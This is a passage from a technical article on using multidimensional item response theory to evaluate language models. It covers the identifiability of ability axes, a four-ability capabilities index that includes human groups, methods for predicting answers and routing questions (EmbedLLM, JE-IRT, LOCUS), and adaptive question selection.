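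But the sparsest axes may not match the names people give them. If every law question needs a little arithmetic, as question 2 does, the sparsest description replaces law ability with the mixture law + 0.2 × maths, because question 2 then has the loadings (0, 1). A's score on this axis is 0.4 instead of 0. An analyst who reads the questions would probably still call the axis "law", although it measures the mixture of skills that the law questions require.

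Other assumptions fix the axes to different degrees:

- **Positive loadings.** The 45-degree turn gave question 1 a negative loading, so a rule against negative loadings would exclude it. The rule settles the signs, but it may leave some room to turn. The loadings of questions 1 and 2 point in directions about 79 degrees apart, so the axes can turn by up to 11 degrees before one of the loadings becomes negative.
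- **Priors.** The usual bell-curve prior doesn't help, because it is round. It penalises only the length of an ability vector, which rotation doesn't change. A prior has to treat some directions differently from others to settle the axes.
- **A Q-matrix.** If the analyst specifies that question 1 requires only maths, any turn that gives it a loading on law breaks the rule. With enough such zeros in the right places, only the scale and sign of each axis remain open.

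JE-IRT's formula rules out stretching the space but still allows rotating it. Every question has a loading vector of length 1, and stretching would change some of those lengths if the vectors point in enough different directions. Rotating all the question and model vectors together changes neither their lengths nor the angles between them, so a single coordinate, such as the 17th number in a model's vector, has no meaning of its own.

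### Four abilities for language models and people

An extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows how much the choice of assumptions can matter. The index gives each language model one number, which doesn't work well when people are included on the same scale. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but score near chance on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, while many language models show the opposite pattern. In September 2026, researchers therefore extended the index to four abilities. They used MIRT with positive loadings and treated nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, as additional test-takers.

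They used benchmark scores rather than answers to single questions, which they acknowledge doesn't fully respect the assumptions of MIRT. Only 6% of the cells in their table had a score, or about six per test-taker. They fitted the formula by drawing many plausible sets of values, and repeated the procedure to see whether the runs agreed.

Without further assumptions, the runs split between two different sets of axes. The researchers then added two priors:

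1. A human group with more expertise must be at least as good on *every* ability as a group with less. For example, a domain expert can't be worse than a skilled generalist on any axis. This alone didn't stop the runs from splitting.
2. Each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the one before it, especially if a long time has passed. The data can override this prior.

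With both priors, all the runs agreed on the axes. With three abilities instead of four, they still split, even with the same priors.

The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most exclusively. These are abstract puzzles for *fluid intelligence*, tests such as GPQA for *scientific knowledge and reasoning*, long tasks such as repairing software for *agentic capabilities*, and old question-answering benchmarks for *legacy QA*. The eight benchmarks that most clearly define *legacy QA* have no scores from models released after mid-2024. This axis may therefore reflect when people used the benchmarks as much as what the benchmarks test, and the priors largely determine where recent models fall on it.

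The priors also improved predictions of left-out scores by about 107 points on the researchers' measure. This is some evidence for the priors but weaker evidence for the axes, because changing only the axes leaves every prediction the same. The gain may come from better guesses about models with few scores. Going from one ability to four with the priors improved predictions by about 1,000 points, so roughly nine tenths of that improvement came from the extra abilities.

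Even after the axes matched across runs, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. On average, these four placed people 2.71 units lower on agentic capabilities and 1.58 units higher on legacy QA than the other six did. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well. MIRT adds abilities together, so a higher value on one axis can offset a lower value on another. The researchers had only a handful of human results on agentic tasks to tell the two placements apart.

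The disagreement affects the conclusions most readers would care about. In the six-run majority, the best language models had reached the level of skilled generalists on agentic tasks by about September 2026, and would pass committees of experts by mid-2027 if the trend continued. In the other four runs, they would soon be ahead of every human group. The best models' fluid intelligence was above the average person's in the majority of runs and below it in the minority.

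### Too few models to estimate the loadings

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty about the axes, even when an analyst's assumptions would fix them in principle. Suppose an item's true loadings are (1, 0), and the analyst estimates them from 112 independent models whose abilities are already known. If the abilities have a standard deviation of 1, the second loading has a standard error of about 0.21, so the item's direction is uncertain by about 12 degrees. Much of this error can average out when an axis is estimated from hundreds of items, but not when the axis is named from the five items with the highest loadings.

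Extra questions don't help much to settle what the dimensions mean. Dimensions get their names from the items, so the number of models matters more. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, adding questions made the estimated abilities more accurate but did little for the item parameters, while adding models did the reverse. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, adding test-takers likewise steadily improved the estimated Q-matrix, but improved the mastery profiles only moderately or not at all.

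The largest study of the problem is by Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks, simulated answers under three common IRT formulas, and checked whether four estimation tools could recover the truth. There were 18,000 simulation conditions. The tools were:

- marginal maximum likelihood, the classical method, which averages over a distribution of abilities;
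- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values;
- variational inference, which approximates the range of plausible values with a simpler distribution;
- a neural estimator with separate networks for models and items.

The classical tools could be too slow or fail on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Qu and colleagues also found that a standard package returned no estimates for simulated benchmarks of 2,000 or 5,000 questions.

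Abilities often don't follow a bell curve. A pool might consist of many small old models and many large new ones, with few in between. Adding dimensions would probably make the estimates less reliable, because each item then has several loadings to estimate from the same number of answers. Jiang and colleagues' result means that a small or unusual pool needs its own simulation before anyone interprets the loadings, but not that IRT fails on language models.

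### Different vectors from the same answers

Patel and colleagues raise a related objection to EmbedLLM, IRT-Net and JE-IRT. All three learn their vectors by gradient descent, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in many small steps. The result can therefore depend on the random start, especially when there are more adjustable numbers than the data can determine.

Their evidence is that when they refitted EmbedLLM's vectors, the new vectors were far from the old ones. They treated the refitted models as clones of the originals. They also refitted the vectors with different questions, with fewer questions, and with predictors of different depths, and the vectors moved a long way each time. Zhuang and colleagues had expected the opposite, writing that models with identical answers should get identical vectors and that EmbedLLM easily meets this condition.

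Rotation can't explain why the models' vectors moved. The questions' loadings were frozen, so rotating only the models' vectors would have changed the predictions a great deal, but few predictions changed. The vectors more likely moved in directions that hardly affect the predictions.

However, the experiment doesn't show how much two complete training runs would differ. One run's coordinates would almost certainly be rotated relative to the other's, which doesn't matter if we care only about distances. A fair test would rotate one space to match the other as closely as possible and then measure the remaining differences. LOCUS also needs this test. Patel and colleagues show that its vectors move little when the questions change, but they use the same trained encoder throughout.

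### Distances between models

Rotation preserves distances, so researchers can check whether similar models lie close together without naming any axis. Stretching an axis, however, can change which models are closest. Suppose a third model, C, has the ability vector (0.2, 0). Model A, at (2, 0), is 1.80 from C and 2.12 from B, so C is its nearest neighbour. If we halve every model's law ability and double all the law loadings, the predictions stay the same, but B becomes A's nearest neighbour, because A is now 1.68 from B and still 1.80 from C.

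EmbedLLM allows exactly this kind of stretching, because its classifier can make up for any change of scale. A safer measure of the distance between two models is the average squared gap between their predicted log-odds:

average over questions of [a·(θ_A − θ_B)]²

M cancels out of this expression, so the measure depends only on the predictions and is the same on any axes.

Zhuang and colleagues labelled the 112 models by six keywords (7B, 13B, 70B, coding, biology or medicine, and physics) and compared the ordinary distances between them. For every keyword, models in the group were closer to each other on average than to models outside it. They fairly call this a sanity check. If each group had an even chance of passing, all six would pass about one time in 64, so the result is probably not luck.

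This is still weak evidence that the vectors capture separate abilities. Three of the six groups are based on size, and models of similar size tend to have similar overall accuracy, so a single ability could place their vectors close together. Common ancestry could also explain why the specialists' vectors are close. Only two models in the pool have "physics" in their names, and both are 7-billion-parameter descendants of Llama. Comparing models of the same size and family, with and without specialised training, would be more informative.

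For each of the 6,216 pairs of models, Patel and colleagues calculated the share of test questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. This disagreement had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with the ordinary distance between the models' LOCUS vectors, and of 0.85 with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the vectors. The rank correlations were 0.88 and 0.89, respectively.

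This is much stronger evidence than the six groups provide, because it covers every pair of models and uses answers that LOCUS didn't see when it computed the vectors. It shows that distance in a trained LOCUS space is a good guide to how similarly two models will answer. But overall accuracy could account for much of the correlation. A model that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 30% of the time must disagree on at least 40% of questions. To find out how much the vectors add, one could test how much better distance correlates with disagreement than the gap in accuracy alone does.

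Grouping the models by distance also put many of the maths specialists together and many of the coding specialists together. Accuracy alone is less likely to explain this, though common ancestry might.

The result of a practical test was less impressive. Patel and colleagues treated the model LOCUS chose for each question as unavailable and used its nearest neighbour instead. This kept up to 85% of the original routing accuracy. LOCUS's original choices answer about 65% of questions correctly, so the replacements would answer at most about 55%, roughly the same as always using the model with the best overall average (55.6%).

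### Groups and directions among questions

JE-IRT also gives each question a vector, so Yao and colleagues could test whether the vectors of questions on the same subject point in similar directions. They sorted the questions from MMLU, which has 57 subjects, into 57 clusters by vector direction, then compared the clusters with the subjects using *normalised mutual information* (NMI). NMI is 1 for identical groupings and close to 0 for unrelated groupings of many questions. It was 0.38 with one text encoder and 0.41 with the other.

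The match was also partial in that only 35% to 37% of the questions belonged to the most common subject in their cluster. Yao and colleagues conclude that language models organise questions by the abilities they require.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Yao and colleagues also found that the clusters aren't clearly separated, so the boundaries between them may be arbitrary. Arbitrary boundaries would match the subjects only partly, whatever the models' abilities were like. The NMI of random clusters also depends on the number of questions. For 57 clusters and 57 subjects, all of equal size, it would be about 0.03 with all 14,042 MMLU questions, but close to 0.3 with a tenth of them.

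The text encoder may also have shaped the clusters. With vectors of 256 numbers and only 112 models, two questions' vectors can differ in many directions without changing any prediction. If Yao and colleagues clustered vectors of that length, the answers don't fully determine the angles between questions. Clustering the raw text embeddings as well would show whether training on the answers made the questions group more or less by subject.

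Yao and colleagues' other test starts with a name and looks for a matching direction. They averaged the vectors of the questions in MMLU's three mathematics subjects, subtracted the average vector of all other questions, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, v, is meant to be an arithmetic direction. A question's score is then

E_Q·v / ‖E_Q‖

which is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector and v. Rotating the whole space turns both vectors together, so the score stays the same. This is an advantage over naming an axis by its correlation with benchmark averages, as Ai2 did for BenchMIRT, because the direction doesn't have to coincide with any axis.

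Physics, economics, statistics and machine learning scored high on the direction, although Yao and colleagues hadn't used them to define it. Some questions from less likely subjects did too, including one from virology about the prevalence of a disease in a city of 250,000 people. As a control, Yao and colleagues repeated the procedure with raw text embeddings, and the highest-scoring questions often contained numbers but required no calculation. Training on models' answers therefore seems to have added information about what a question requires.

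This is the best evidence so far that a direction in such a space can have a meaning, because it has a control and extends to subjects that didn't define the direction. The individual examples are less convincing. The virology question seems to be missing the number of people with the disease, so no calculation can answer it. Another question, about how many times larger Japan's GDP per person was in 2016 than in 1950, mostly tests whether a model knows the figures.

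Two further checks would strengthen the case. The first would be to build directions from random sets of questions and see whether those also seem to have a theme, since Hardy and colleagues found that factors could fit well even with shuffled benchmark labels. The second would be to compare models' results in maths and virology. If v represents arithmetic, models that are unusually good at maths for their overall level should also be unusually good at the virology questions with high scores, but have no such advantage on the rest of virology.

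## Predicting answers to unseen questions and benchmarks

Rotating the axes of an ability space changes none of the predictions, so researchers can test how well ability vectors predict without agreeing on what the dimensions mean. The choice of which questions to hide from the method matters more. If they hide random questions from benchmarks the method has already seen, a hidden question about kidney function will probably resemble dozens of old ones. A method could pass this test just by recording how well each model does on each familiar kind of question, as a table of averages does. Hiding a whole benchmark is a harder test because there may be nothing similar to learn from.

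### New questions from familiar benchmarks

Yao and colleagues compared several methods on 3,000 test questions from the EmbedLLM dataset. The three simplest methods predict whichever result, correct or incorrect, was more common in the training data.

| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| One vote for everything | 63.40% |
| One vote per language model | 63.59% |
| One vote per benchmark | 71.09% |
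| Nearest neighbours | 71.52% |
| EmbedLLM | 74.09% |

Nearest neighbours is the most useful baseline. It finds the training questions whose text embeddings are closest to the new question's, and predicts that a language model will answer correctly if it got most of them right. It uses the same text and answers as EmbedLLM but fits no vectors, so EmbedLLM's lead of 2.6 points is a reasonable first estimate of how much the fitted vectors help.

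Yao and colleagues show JE-IRT's best overall accuracy only on a graph, where it is slightly above EmbedLLM's. For ten language models picked at random, they report an average accuracy of 74.7% with the larger text encoder and 73.9% with the encoder that EmbedLLM uses. Accuracy varied by about two points from model to model, so these averages can't establish how large JE-IRT's lead is.

The vote per benchmark is a less reliable baseline, because its score is higher than the rule Yao and colleagues describe should produce. The rule makes one prediction for all 112 models on each benchmark. On MMLU, which supplies 39% of the questions, the models are right 53% of the time, so a single prediction can be right only about 53% of the time there. Over all ten benchmarks, the average accuracies imply a score of about 64%. A separate vote for each model on each benchmark could plausibly reach 71%,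 but that wouldn't explain why the single overall vote is also about four points higher than the averages imply. The marks or the test questions may differ too.

More training questions of the same kind would probably not help much. Zhuang and colleagues found that EmbedLLM's accuracy rose from 64.4% with 1,000 training questions to 73.3% with 5,000, but only to 74.1% with all 29,000. Nearest neighbours also levelled off, reaching 70.8% with 5,000 questions and 71.5% with all of them.

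### When other models have already answered

BenchMIRT's results come from an easier test, because it had data on how other models answered the same questions and could estimate how hard each one was. Ai2 used it to predict a model's answers to questions where that model's own answers had been left out of the data, and 79% of the predictions were correct. Predictions based only on the model's overall benchmark score were correct 70% of the time.

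Differences in question difficulty alone can produce a gain of this size. Suppose every model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on half of a benchmark's questions and a 0.3 chance on the other half. A rule based on the average, 0.6, predicts success every time and is right 60% of the time. A rule that predicts success on the easy half and failure on the hard half is right 80% of the time, even though the models don't differ. Testing whether BenchMIRT's second dimension helps would require comparing the two-dimensional model with a one-dimensional fit.

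Ai2 also reports that the benchmark average is slightly better than BenchMIRT at *ranking* models on randomly held-out questions. This makes sense because a model's average on some questions from a benchmark directly estimates its average on the others. Errors in predicting single answers mostly cancel out in a ranking. BenchMIRT also describes a model's results on 16 benchmarks with only a few numbers, so it may miss a strength that shows up on just one benchmark.

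### Why accuracy is a blunt measure

Accuracy counts a predicted chance of 0.51 and one of 0.99 equally as predictions of success, so it ignores most of what a method has learned. This is why a separate majority vote for each language model is only 0.2 points more accurate than a single overall vote. The best of the 112 models answers only 55.6% of questions correctly, so the separate votes predict failure for nearly all of them, whether a model is right 45% or 20% of the time.

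Patel and colleagues trained five methods on 1,024 questions per model. The k-means method sorts the training questions into clusters by their text and predicts that a model will do as well on a new question as it did, on average, in the nearest cluster. The table also shows how often routing with each method chose a model that answered correctly.

| Method | Prediction, all | Routing, all | Prediction, ASDiv | Routing, ASDiv |
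|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCUS | 70.03% | 64.70% | 96.50% | 64.65% |
| IRT-Net | 70.12% | 63.37% | 96.22% | 43.94% |
| EmbedLLM | 69.47% | 59.60% | 94.95% | 25.25% |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.27% | 62.90% | 94.19% | 39.39% |
| k-means | 69.57% | 66.20% | 96.74% | 60.10% |

All five methods predict whether an answer will be correct with between 69% and 70.2% accuracy. On ASDiv, they all reach at least 94% by predicting failure almost every time. But a router has to identify the model with the best chance of answering correctly, even if every model's chance is below 0.5, and on this task the methods differ by up to 39 points.

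A method can achieve high accuracy on a benchmark by learning only that the benchmark is hard. On TruthfulQA, LOCUS's accuracy was exactly 69.12% with 256 training questions, with 512, and with a different text encoder, most likely because it predicted that every answer would be wrong. With 1,024 questions, its accuracy fell slightly to 67.43%, though its predictions may have become more informative.

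Log-likelihood would show such differences because it uses the predicted chances. Suppose a model has a 0.95 chance of success on half of the questions and a 0.55 chance on the other half. One method predicts these chances exactly, while a second predicts 0.75 for every question. Both methods predict success every time, so both have an accuracy of 75%, but the first has a lower average binary cross-entropy (0.44, compared with 0.56 for the second).

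A method is *calibrated* if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 0.7 chance are correct, and likewise for other probabilities. This matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to decide whether a cheap model is good enough. But a calibrated method may not be able to tell easy questions from hard ones. If 75% of all answers are correct, a method that always predicts 0.75 is perfectly calibrated. Log-likelihood rewards both calibration and the ability to tell questions apart.

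The methods also perform similarly on finer measures, in the results available. *Generalising LLM Routing using Past Performance Retrieval* (Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and Gourru, 2026) measured the average squared error of the predicted chances of a correct answer on the EmbedLLM dataset. The error was 0.188 for nearest neighbours, 0.187 for a cluster-based method, and 0.187 for the paper's own router, a small neural network that reweights the neighbours' results. Always predicting the dataset's average accuracy would give about 0.24, so all three explain only a little over a fifth of the variance in single answers. They were also nearly equal at ranking the models on each question.

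AUC also doesn't depend on a cut-off at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues used their 35 maths abilities to predict each model's results on questions left out of the ability estimates. For the first six models they list, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.87 when both sets of questions came from the same benchmark. The average AUC across all 41 models was between 0.77 and 0.86 when they estimated the abilities on one maths benchmark and predicted answers on another.

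They compare these figures with an AUC of 0.50 for a model's average accuracy and for a single IRT ability. But they calculate AUC separately for each model, so any method that predicts the same chance of success on every question must score 0.50, however well it estimates the model's overall ability. A fairer baseline would combine a single ability with an estimate of each question's difficulty. Two of the three benchmarks also overlap, because many of MMLU-Pro's maths questions come from MMLU.

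### Predicting average scores on a new benchmark

Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, combined MIRT with question embeddings and found that the embeddings improved predictions within one scenario (one kind of test). They call generalising from one scenario to another a central open challenge.

Zhuang and colleagues tested a mild form of it. For each of the ten benchmarks in their dataset, they did the following:

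1. They trained EmbedLLM on the other nine, which gave every language model a vector that owed nothing to the tenth.
2. They split the 112 models at random into two groups. On one group, they fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's average accuracy on the tenth benchmark from its vector.
3. They predicted the averages of the other group and compared the predicted order of the models with the true order, using Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.
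4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 with 100 random splits and counted how often the agreement was statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Held-out benchmark | Significant splits out of 100 |
|---|---|
| MathQA, LogiQA, MedMCQA | 100 each |
| PIQA | 98 |
| TruthfulQA | 96 |
| MMLU | 94 |
| GSM8K | 93 |
| GPQA | 10 |
| ASDiv | 6 |
| SocialIQA | 3 |

Even if the vectors contained no information, about five splits in 100 would be significant by chance, so the last three results are close to complete failure. These are also the three benchmarks where scores are near guessing level or the marking is faulty. That leaves few lasting differences between the models' averages to predict, so the failures are only weak evidence against the vectors.

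The seven successes are also only weak evidence in their favour. If a fifth of the models were in the test group, a tau of about 0.3 would be significant. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, which corresponds to a tau of a little over 0.5. If the correlations are similar here, ranking the models by their average score on the other nine benchmarks would usually give a significant tau too, but Zhuang and colleagues don't report how well that average predicts. Many of the 112 models also share a base model, so the regression may have been trained on models closely related to those whose scores it had to predict.

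The regression also needs other models' scores on the new benchmark. The procedure can therefore estimate one more model's MMLU score without running the benchmark on it, but it can't predict results on a benchmark that no model has been tested on.

### Which benchmarks help to predict which

Zhuang and colleagues extended this test to find out what each benchmark contributes. Suppose the aim is to predict scores on MathQA, and the question is how much GSM8K helps. They trained EmbedLLM once on all the benchmarks except MathQA and once on all except MathQA and GSM8K, then ran the regression on both sets of vectors. The *contribution score* is

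C = error without GSM8K − error with GSM8K

where the error is the total of the mean squared errors over the 100 splits. A positive score means that GSM8K helped. Here the score was 0.271. In the other maths pairs they report, MathQA contributed 0.190 to the prediction of ASDiv, and ASDiv contributed 0.103 to the prediction of MathQA.

If the total is a plain sum, 0.271 is an improvement of about 0.0027 per split. That would be useful, since it is enough to reduce a typical error from 7 percentage points to 4.7. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the vectors reflect how much mathematics the models know. The three pairs fit that conclusion, but there are 90 possible pairs, and the evidence would be more convincing if maths benchmarks improved predictions for each other more than, say, medical questions did. ASDiv is also an odd source of information about mathematics, because its scores probably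 depend on how a model formats its answers.

Each score also comes from comparing two separate training runs. If the instability that Patel and colleagues found in EmbedLLM's vectors affects the regression error, some of the smaller contributions may be noise. Training each version several times would show how large the noise is.

Adding up the scores for each benchmark showed that MMLU helped most with predicting the other benchmarks, and that predictions for GPQA got worse when other benchmarks were added to the training data. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the first result to MMLU's range of subjects, but MMLU also contains far more questions than any other benchmark, so a fair test would compare removing it with removing the same number of questions at random. The researchers suggest that GPQA predictions got worse because success on easier questions doesn't carry over to very hard ones.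 But if most models were guessing on GPQA, any pattern the regression found between the vectors and the scores would be mostly accidental, which alone would make predictions worse.

### Predicting single answers on a new benchmark

Yao and colleagues tested JE-IRT in a harder setting, using no answers from the held-out benchmark. They trained it on nine benchmarks, then predicted every model's answer to each question in the tenth from the question's text. Accuracy was lower than with training on all ten, and the size of the drop varied widely depending on which benchmark they held out.

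Yao and colleagues attribute the differences to the directions of the question vectors. If the new questions' vectors point the same way as those of the training questions, the new questions should require abilities that JE-IRT has already estimated. To measure this, they scale each question's vector to length 1, then average the vectors within the benchmark and, separately, those of all the other questions. The *alignment* is the cosine of the angle between the two averages, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

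| Held-out benchmark | Alignment, ModernBERT | Alignment, sentence encoder | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 0.97 | 0.97 | small |
| MathQA | 0.97 | 0.96 | small |
| MMLU | 0.93 | 0.73 | large |
| GPQA | 0.85 | 0.61 | small with ModernBERT, large with the other |
| PIQA | 0.71 | 0.17 | large |
| GSM8K | 0.36 | 0.52 | large |

GPQA fits the explanation especially well. Its alignment is much lower with the sentence encoder than with ModernBERT, and the large fall occurs only with the sentence encoder. The questions and answers are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from where the encoder and the trained adapter place the questions.

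MMLU doesn't fit, since its alignment with ModernBERT is higher than GPQA's but its accuracy falls far more. Yao and colleagues point out that MMLU covers 57 subjects and one average direction can't represent them all. If half of a benchmark's questions point 60 degrees to the left of the training questions' average direction and half point 60 degrees to the right, the benchmark's average direction matches the training average and the alignment is 1, even though every question is 60 degrees away from that average. Measuring the angle between each new question and the nearest training questions would avoid this problem.

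Leaving out MMLU also removes more than a third of the training data, but losing whole subjects seems to matter more than having fewer questions. When Zhuang and colleagues trained EmbedLLM on a random 15,000 questions instead of 29,000, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

Difficulty may also explain some of the pattern. Models answer 78% of PIQA questions correctly, compared with about 39% of the questions in the other nine benchmarks, so a method trained on those nine will probably predict too many failures on PIQA. In JE-IRT, this would be an error in the *length* of the question vectors, which does not affect alignment. Results on MathQA and LogiQA are easier to predict because models usually fail their questions. Always predicting failure would be right about 67% and 71% of the time, respectively, so a small fall in accuracy on these benchmarks is weak evidence that JE-IRT can predict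 which models will succeed.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that JE-IRT can't estimate a model's ability in a given direction without training questions that point that way, so they recommend training it on a broad range of benchmarks.

### Routing as a practical check

Routing, or choosing a model for each question, tests whether the vectors can distinguish between models on a particular question. Using only the question's text, JE-IRT reached 65.17% with ModernBERT and 64.33% with the sentence encoder on Yao and colleagues' test questions. The best single model reached 55.58%, and using the best model for each benchmark reached 61.95%.

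JE-IRT's lead of 3.2 points over the rule of picking the best model for each benchmark is the strongest result in favour of the vectors. That rule already benefits from the odd marks on ASDiv, so JE-IRT must have found useful differences *within* benchmarks, perhaps between subjects in MMLU. But a method could find such differences without fitted vectors.

In Patel and colleagues' comparison, k-means routed 66.20% of questions to a model that answered correctly, and LOCUS routed 64.70%, a gap of 45 questions out of 3,000. If the two methods' results differed on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.8 points, so the gap may be due to chance. However, k-means was also ahead with 512 training questions, and slightly behind with 256. These results show no sign that LOCUS's attention layers make it a better router.

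ASDiv also accounts for much of LOCUS's lead over the other fitted methods. The published percentages imply that 198 of the 3,000 test questions come from ASDiv. Without them, k-means would route 66.6% of questions successfully, LOCUS and IRT-Net 64.7% each, nearest neighbours 64.6% and EmbedLLM 62.0%. LOCUS's advantage over IRT-Net therefore comes entirely from ASDiv, where success probably depends on formatting.

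Patel and colleagues reply that k-means can't provide model embeddings for other uses, such as finding similar models. But k-means gives each model a vector of accuracies, one per cluster, and Varangot-Reille and colleagues describe a cluster-based router that represents models this way. Each accuracy is easy to interpret if the questions in its cluster have something in common.

Newer and larger comparisons give similar results. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) covers 33 language models, 21 datasets and ten routing methods. Most methods perform alike, and several, including commercial ones, don't reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes the benchmark's average scores. The best single model answers 68.01% of questions correctly, EmbedLLM 71.24%, and Avengers, a method that clusters questions by their text, 71.94%. Choosing the best model for each dataset in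 hindsight gives 73.10%.

An oracle that picks a successful model whenever there is one would reach 91.64%, but much of the gap between it and real routers may be luck. If 33 models each have an independent 10% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one will succeed 97% of the time, but no router could know in advance which one. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routers on five benchmarks, including the EmbedLLM dataset. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, *The Routing Plateau* attributes much of the gap to the routers' failure to learn which individual questions a model gets right, and finds nearest neighbours competitive with more complex routers.

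Varangot-Reille and colleagues reach the same conclusion about nearest neighbours on five benchmarks. Their experiment on another dataset suggests that a router may need little detail. Nearest neighbours did as well there with 53 past questions as with 535. The method averaged each model's results over the 40 closest questions, so with 53 to choose from, it used nearly the same questions every time. This is close to sending every question to the model with the best overall average.

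They also checked whether routers merely recognise a benchmark's format by having a language model rewrite questions from three datasets in the short, careless style of real users. The routers' best performance changed by no more than two points, though the rewriting kept the content, so a router could still recognise the topic. On the EmbedLLM dataset, their three routers matched the best single model at about half the cost, a saving that may matter more in practice than the accuracy.

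### Beyond averages and topic

Predictions from fitted vectors are between zero and about three points more accurate than predictions from a model's average results on similar questions. The upper figure is EmbedLLM's lead over nearest neighbours. In Patel and colleagues' comparison, which used fewer training questions, the best fitted method was only half a point ahead of k-means. For routing, fitted methods don't consistently beat averages over clusters. Finer measures could still show an advantage, but squared error hasn't so far.

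The main obstacle seems to be estimating the difficulty of individual questions from their text. Yao and colleagues fitted a Rasch model, which has only one ability per language model and uses no text, to the answers in their test set, and it reproduced 81.09% of them. EmbedLLM, with 252 numbers per language model, predicted 74.09% when it had only the text of the questions. The Rasch model has an advantage because it was fitted to the test answers. But it estimates each question's difficulty from 112 answers, so any one answer has little influence, and the advantage probably explains only a small part of the seven-point gap.

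Knowing how hard each question is therefore appears to help prediction more than knowing a model's strengths in great detail. The text encoders in use provide little information about difficulty, and changing the encoder has made little difference. Patel and colleagues tried four encoders with LOCUS, and its accuracy with 1,024 training questions stayed between 67.7% and 70.3%. Varangot-Reille and colleagues found no significant difference between a small encoder that represents each question with 256 numbers and a commercial one that uses 3,072.

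## Placing a new model from a few answers

A newly released language model has an empty row in the correctness matrix. Researchers have already estimated the questions' loadings and difficulties from earlier models' answers, so only the new model's ability vector is unknown. They can hold those estimates fixed, give the model some of the questions, and estimate its vector from which ones it answers correctly. If a few dozen answers are enough, they don't have to run the model on whole benchmarks.

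JE-IRT places a new model by logistic regression. The question vectors are frozen, so the only unknowns are the d numbers in the new model's vector, which are the regression's coefficients. Each question vector's direction supplies the d inputs, and its length is a fixed offset. Yao and colleagues point out that the number of answers needed grows in proportion to d.

They tested this on two groups of models. For the first, they picked ten of the 112 models in the EmbedLLM dataset at random. They left out one at a time, trained JE-IRT on the other 111, and fitted the missing model's vector to between 1% and 100% of its training answers. For the second, they added six more recent models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, and used eight benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of test answers that JE-IRT predicted correctly with each of its two text encoders.

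| Share of answers used | Ten older models, ModernBERT | Ten older models, sentence encoder | Six newer models, ModernBERT | Six newer models, sentence encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.03 | 72.30 | 63.15 | 73.45 |
| 5% | 73.86 | 73.63 | 65.09 | 73.67 |
| 20% | 74.35 | 73.78 | 70.02 | 74.69 |
| 100% | 74.30 | 73.81 | 72.42 | 75.42 |
| Joint training with all models | 74.69 | 73.85 | – | – |

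With 10% of the answers, accuracy for the ten older models was within half a point of joint training, but 10% is still about 2,900 answers. With 1%, or about 290, accuracy was 71% to 72%, hardly better than one majority vote per benchmark. Many of the other 111 models also share a base model with these ten, an advantage that a really new model might lack.

For the six newer models, the ModernBERT version did much worse with little data. If the vectors had 256 numbers, 290 answers are too few to determine them. Some vector would almost certainly reproduce all 290 marks exactly, and the result would then depend on where the fitting started and when it stopped. Even with all the answers, ModernBERT was still three points behind the sentence encoder, though it had been slightly ahead on the older models. Too few answers can't explain that gap. Its question vectors may be too closely adapted to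 the original pool, since a frozen space can describe a new model only by the kinds of difference it learned from the old ones.

The sentence encoder's results look much better, but they are hard to judge from accuracy alone. If the newer models answer around 70% of the questions correctly, predicting success every time would be about as accurate.

LOCUS uses an encoder that turns a new model's marked answers into a vector in one pass, with no further fitting. Patel and colleagues trained the encoder on 8 to 92 models, with 1,024 answers from each, and then placed 16 other models using 16 to 1,024 answers. Predictions from about 128 answers were nearly as accurate as those from larger samples. Accuracy was also less than one point below that of an encoder trained on all the models, including the 16.

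The encoder can estimate a vector of 128 numbers from only 128 marks because training has already narrowed down which vectors are plausible, much as a prior does in MIRT. The vector also doesn't need to be very precise to reach this accuracy. With 128 answers spread over ten benchmarks, the encoder gets about 13 marks from each, which is enough for a rough average.

### Choosing the next question

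Random questions waste some of the answers, since a strong model's success on an easy question was expected anyway. Adaptive testing avoids this by choosing each question in light of the answers so far. In the 2PL, the *Fisher information* of an item measures how much its answer is expected to narrow down the ability:

I = a² p (1 − p)

Here a is the item's discrimination and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. Suppose a model's estimated ability is 1, and three items are available:

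| | Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Item 3 is the best choice because it discriminates well and the model is equally likely to pass or fail it. Information adds up over answers, and the variance of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the total information. A standard normal prior contributes 1, so after 16 answers that each add 1, the total is 17 and the standard error is about 0.24.

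With several abilities, an item is informative only about the mixture of abilities that it draws on. The tester therefore has to decide which uncertainty matters most. Krumdick and colleagues use a criterion called *V-optimality*, which chooses the item expected to do most to reduce the uncertainty of the predictions for the questions of interest. Let C be the current covariance matrix of the ability estimates, K the item's loadings, and M the sum of a²KKᵀ over all the questions to be predicted. The total variance of their predicted log-odds is the trace of MC, and an answer to the candidate item should reduce it by

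s = w a² cᵀMc / (1 + w a² Kᵀc), where c = CK and w = p(1 − p)

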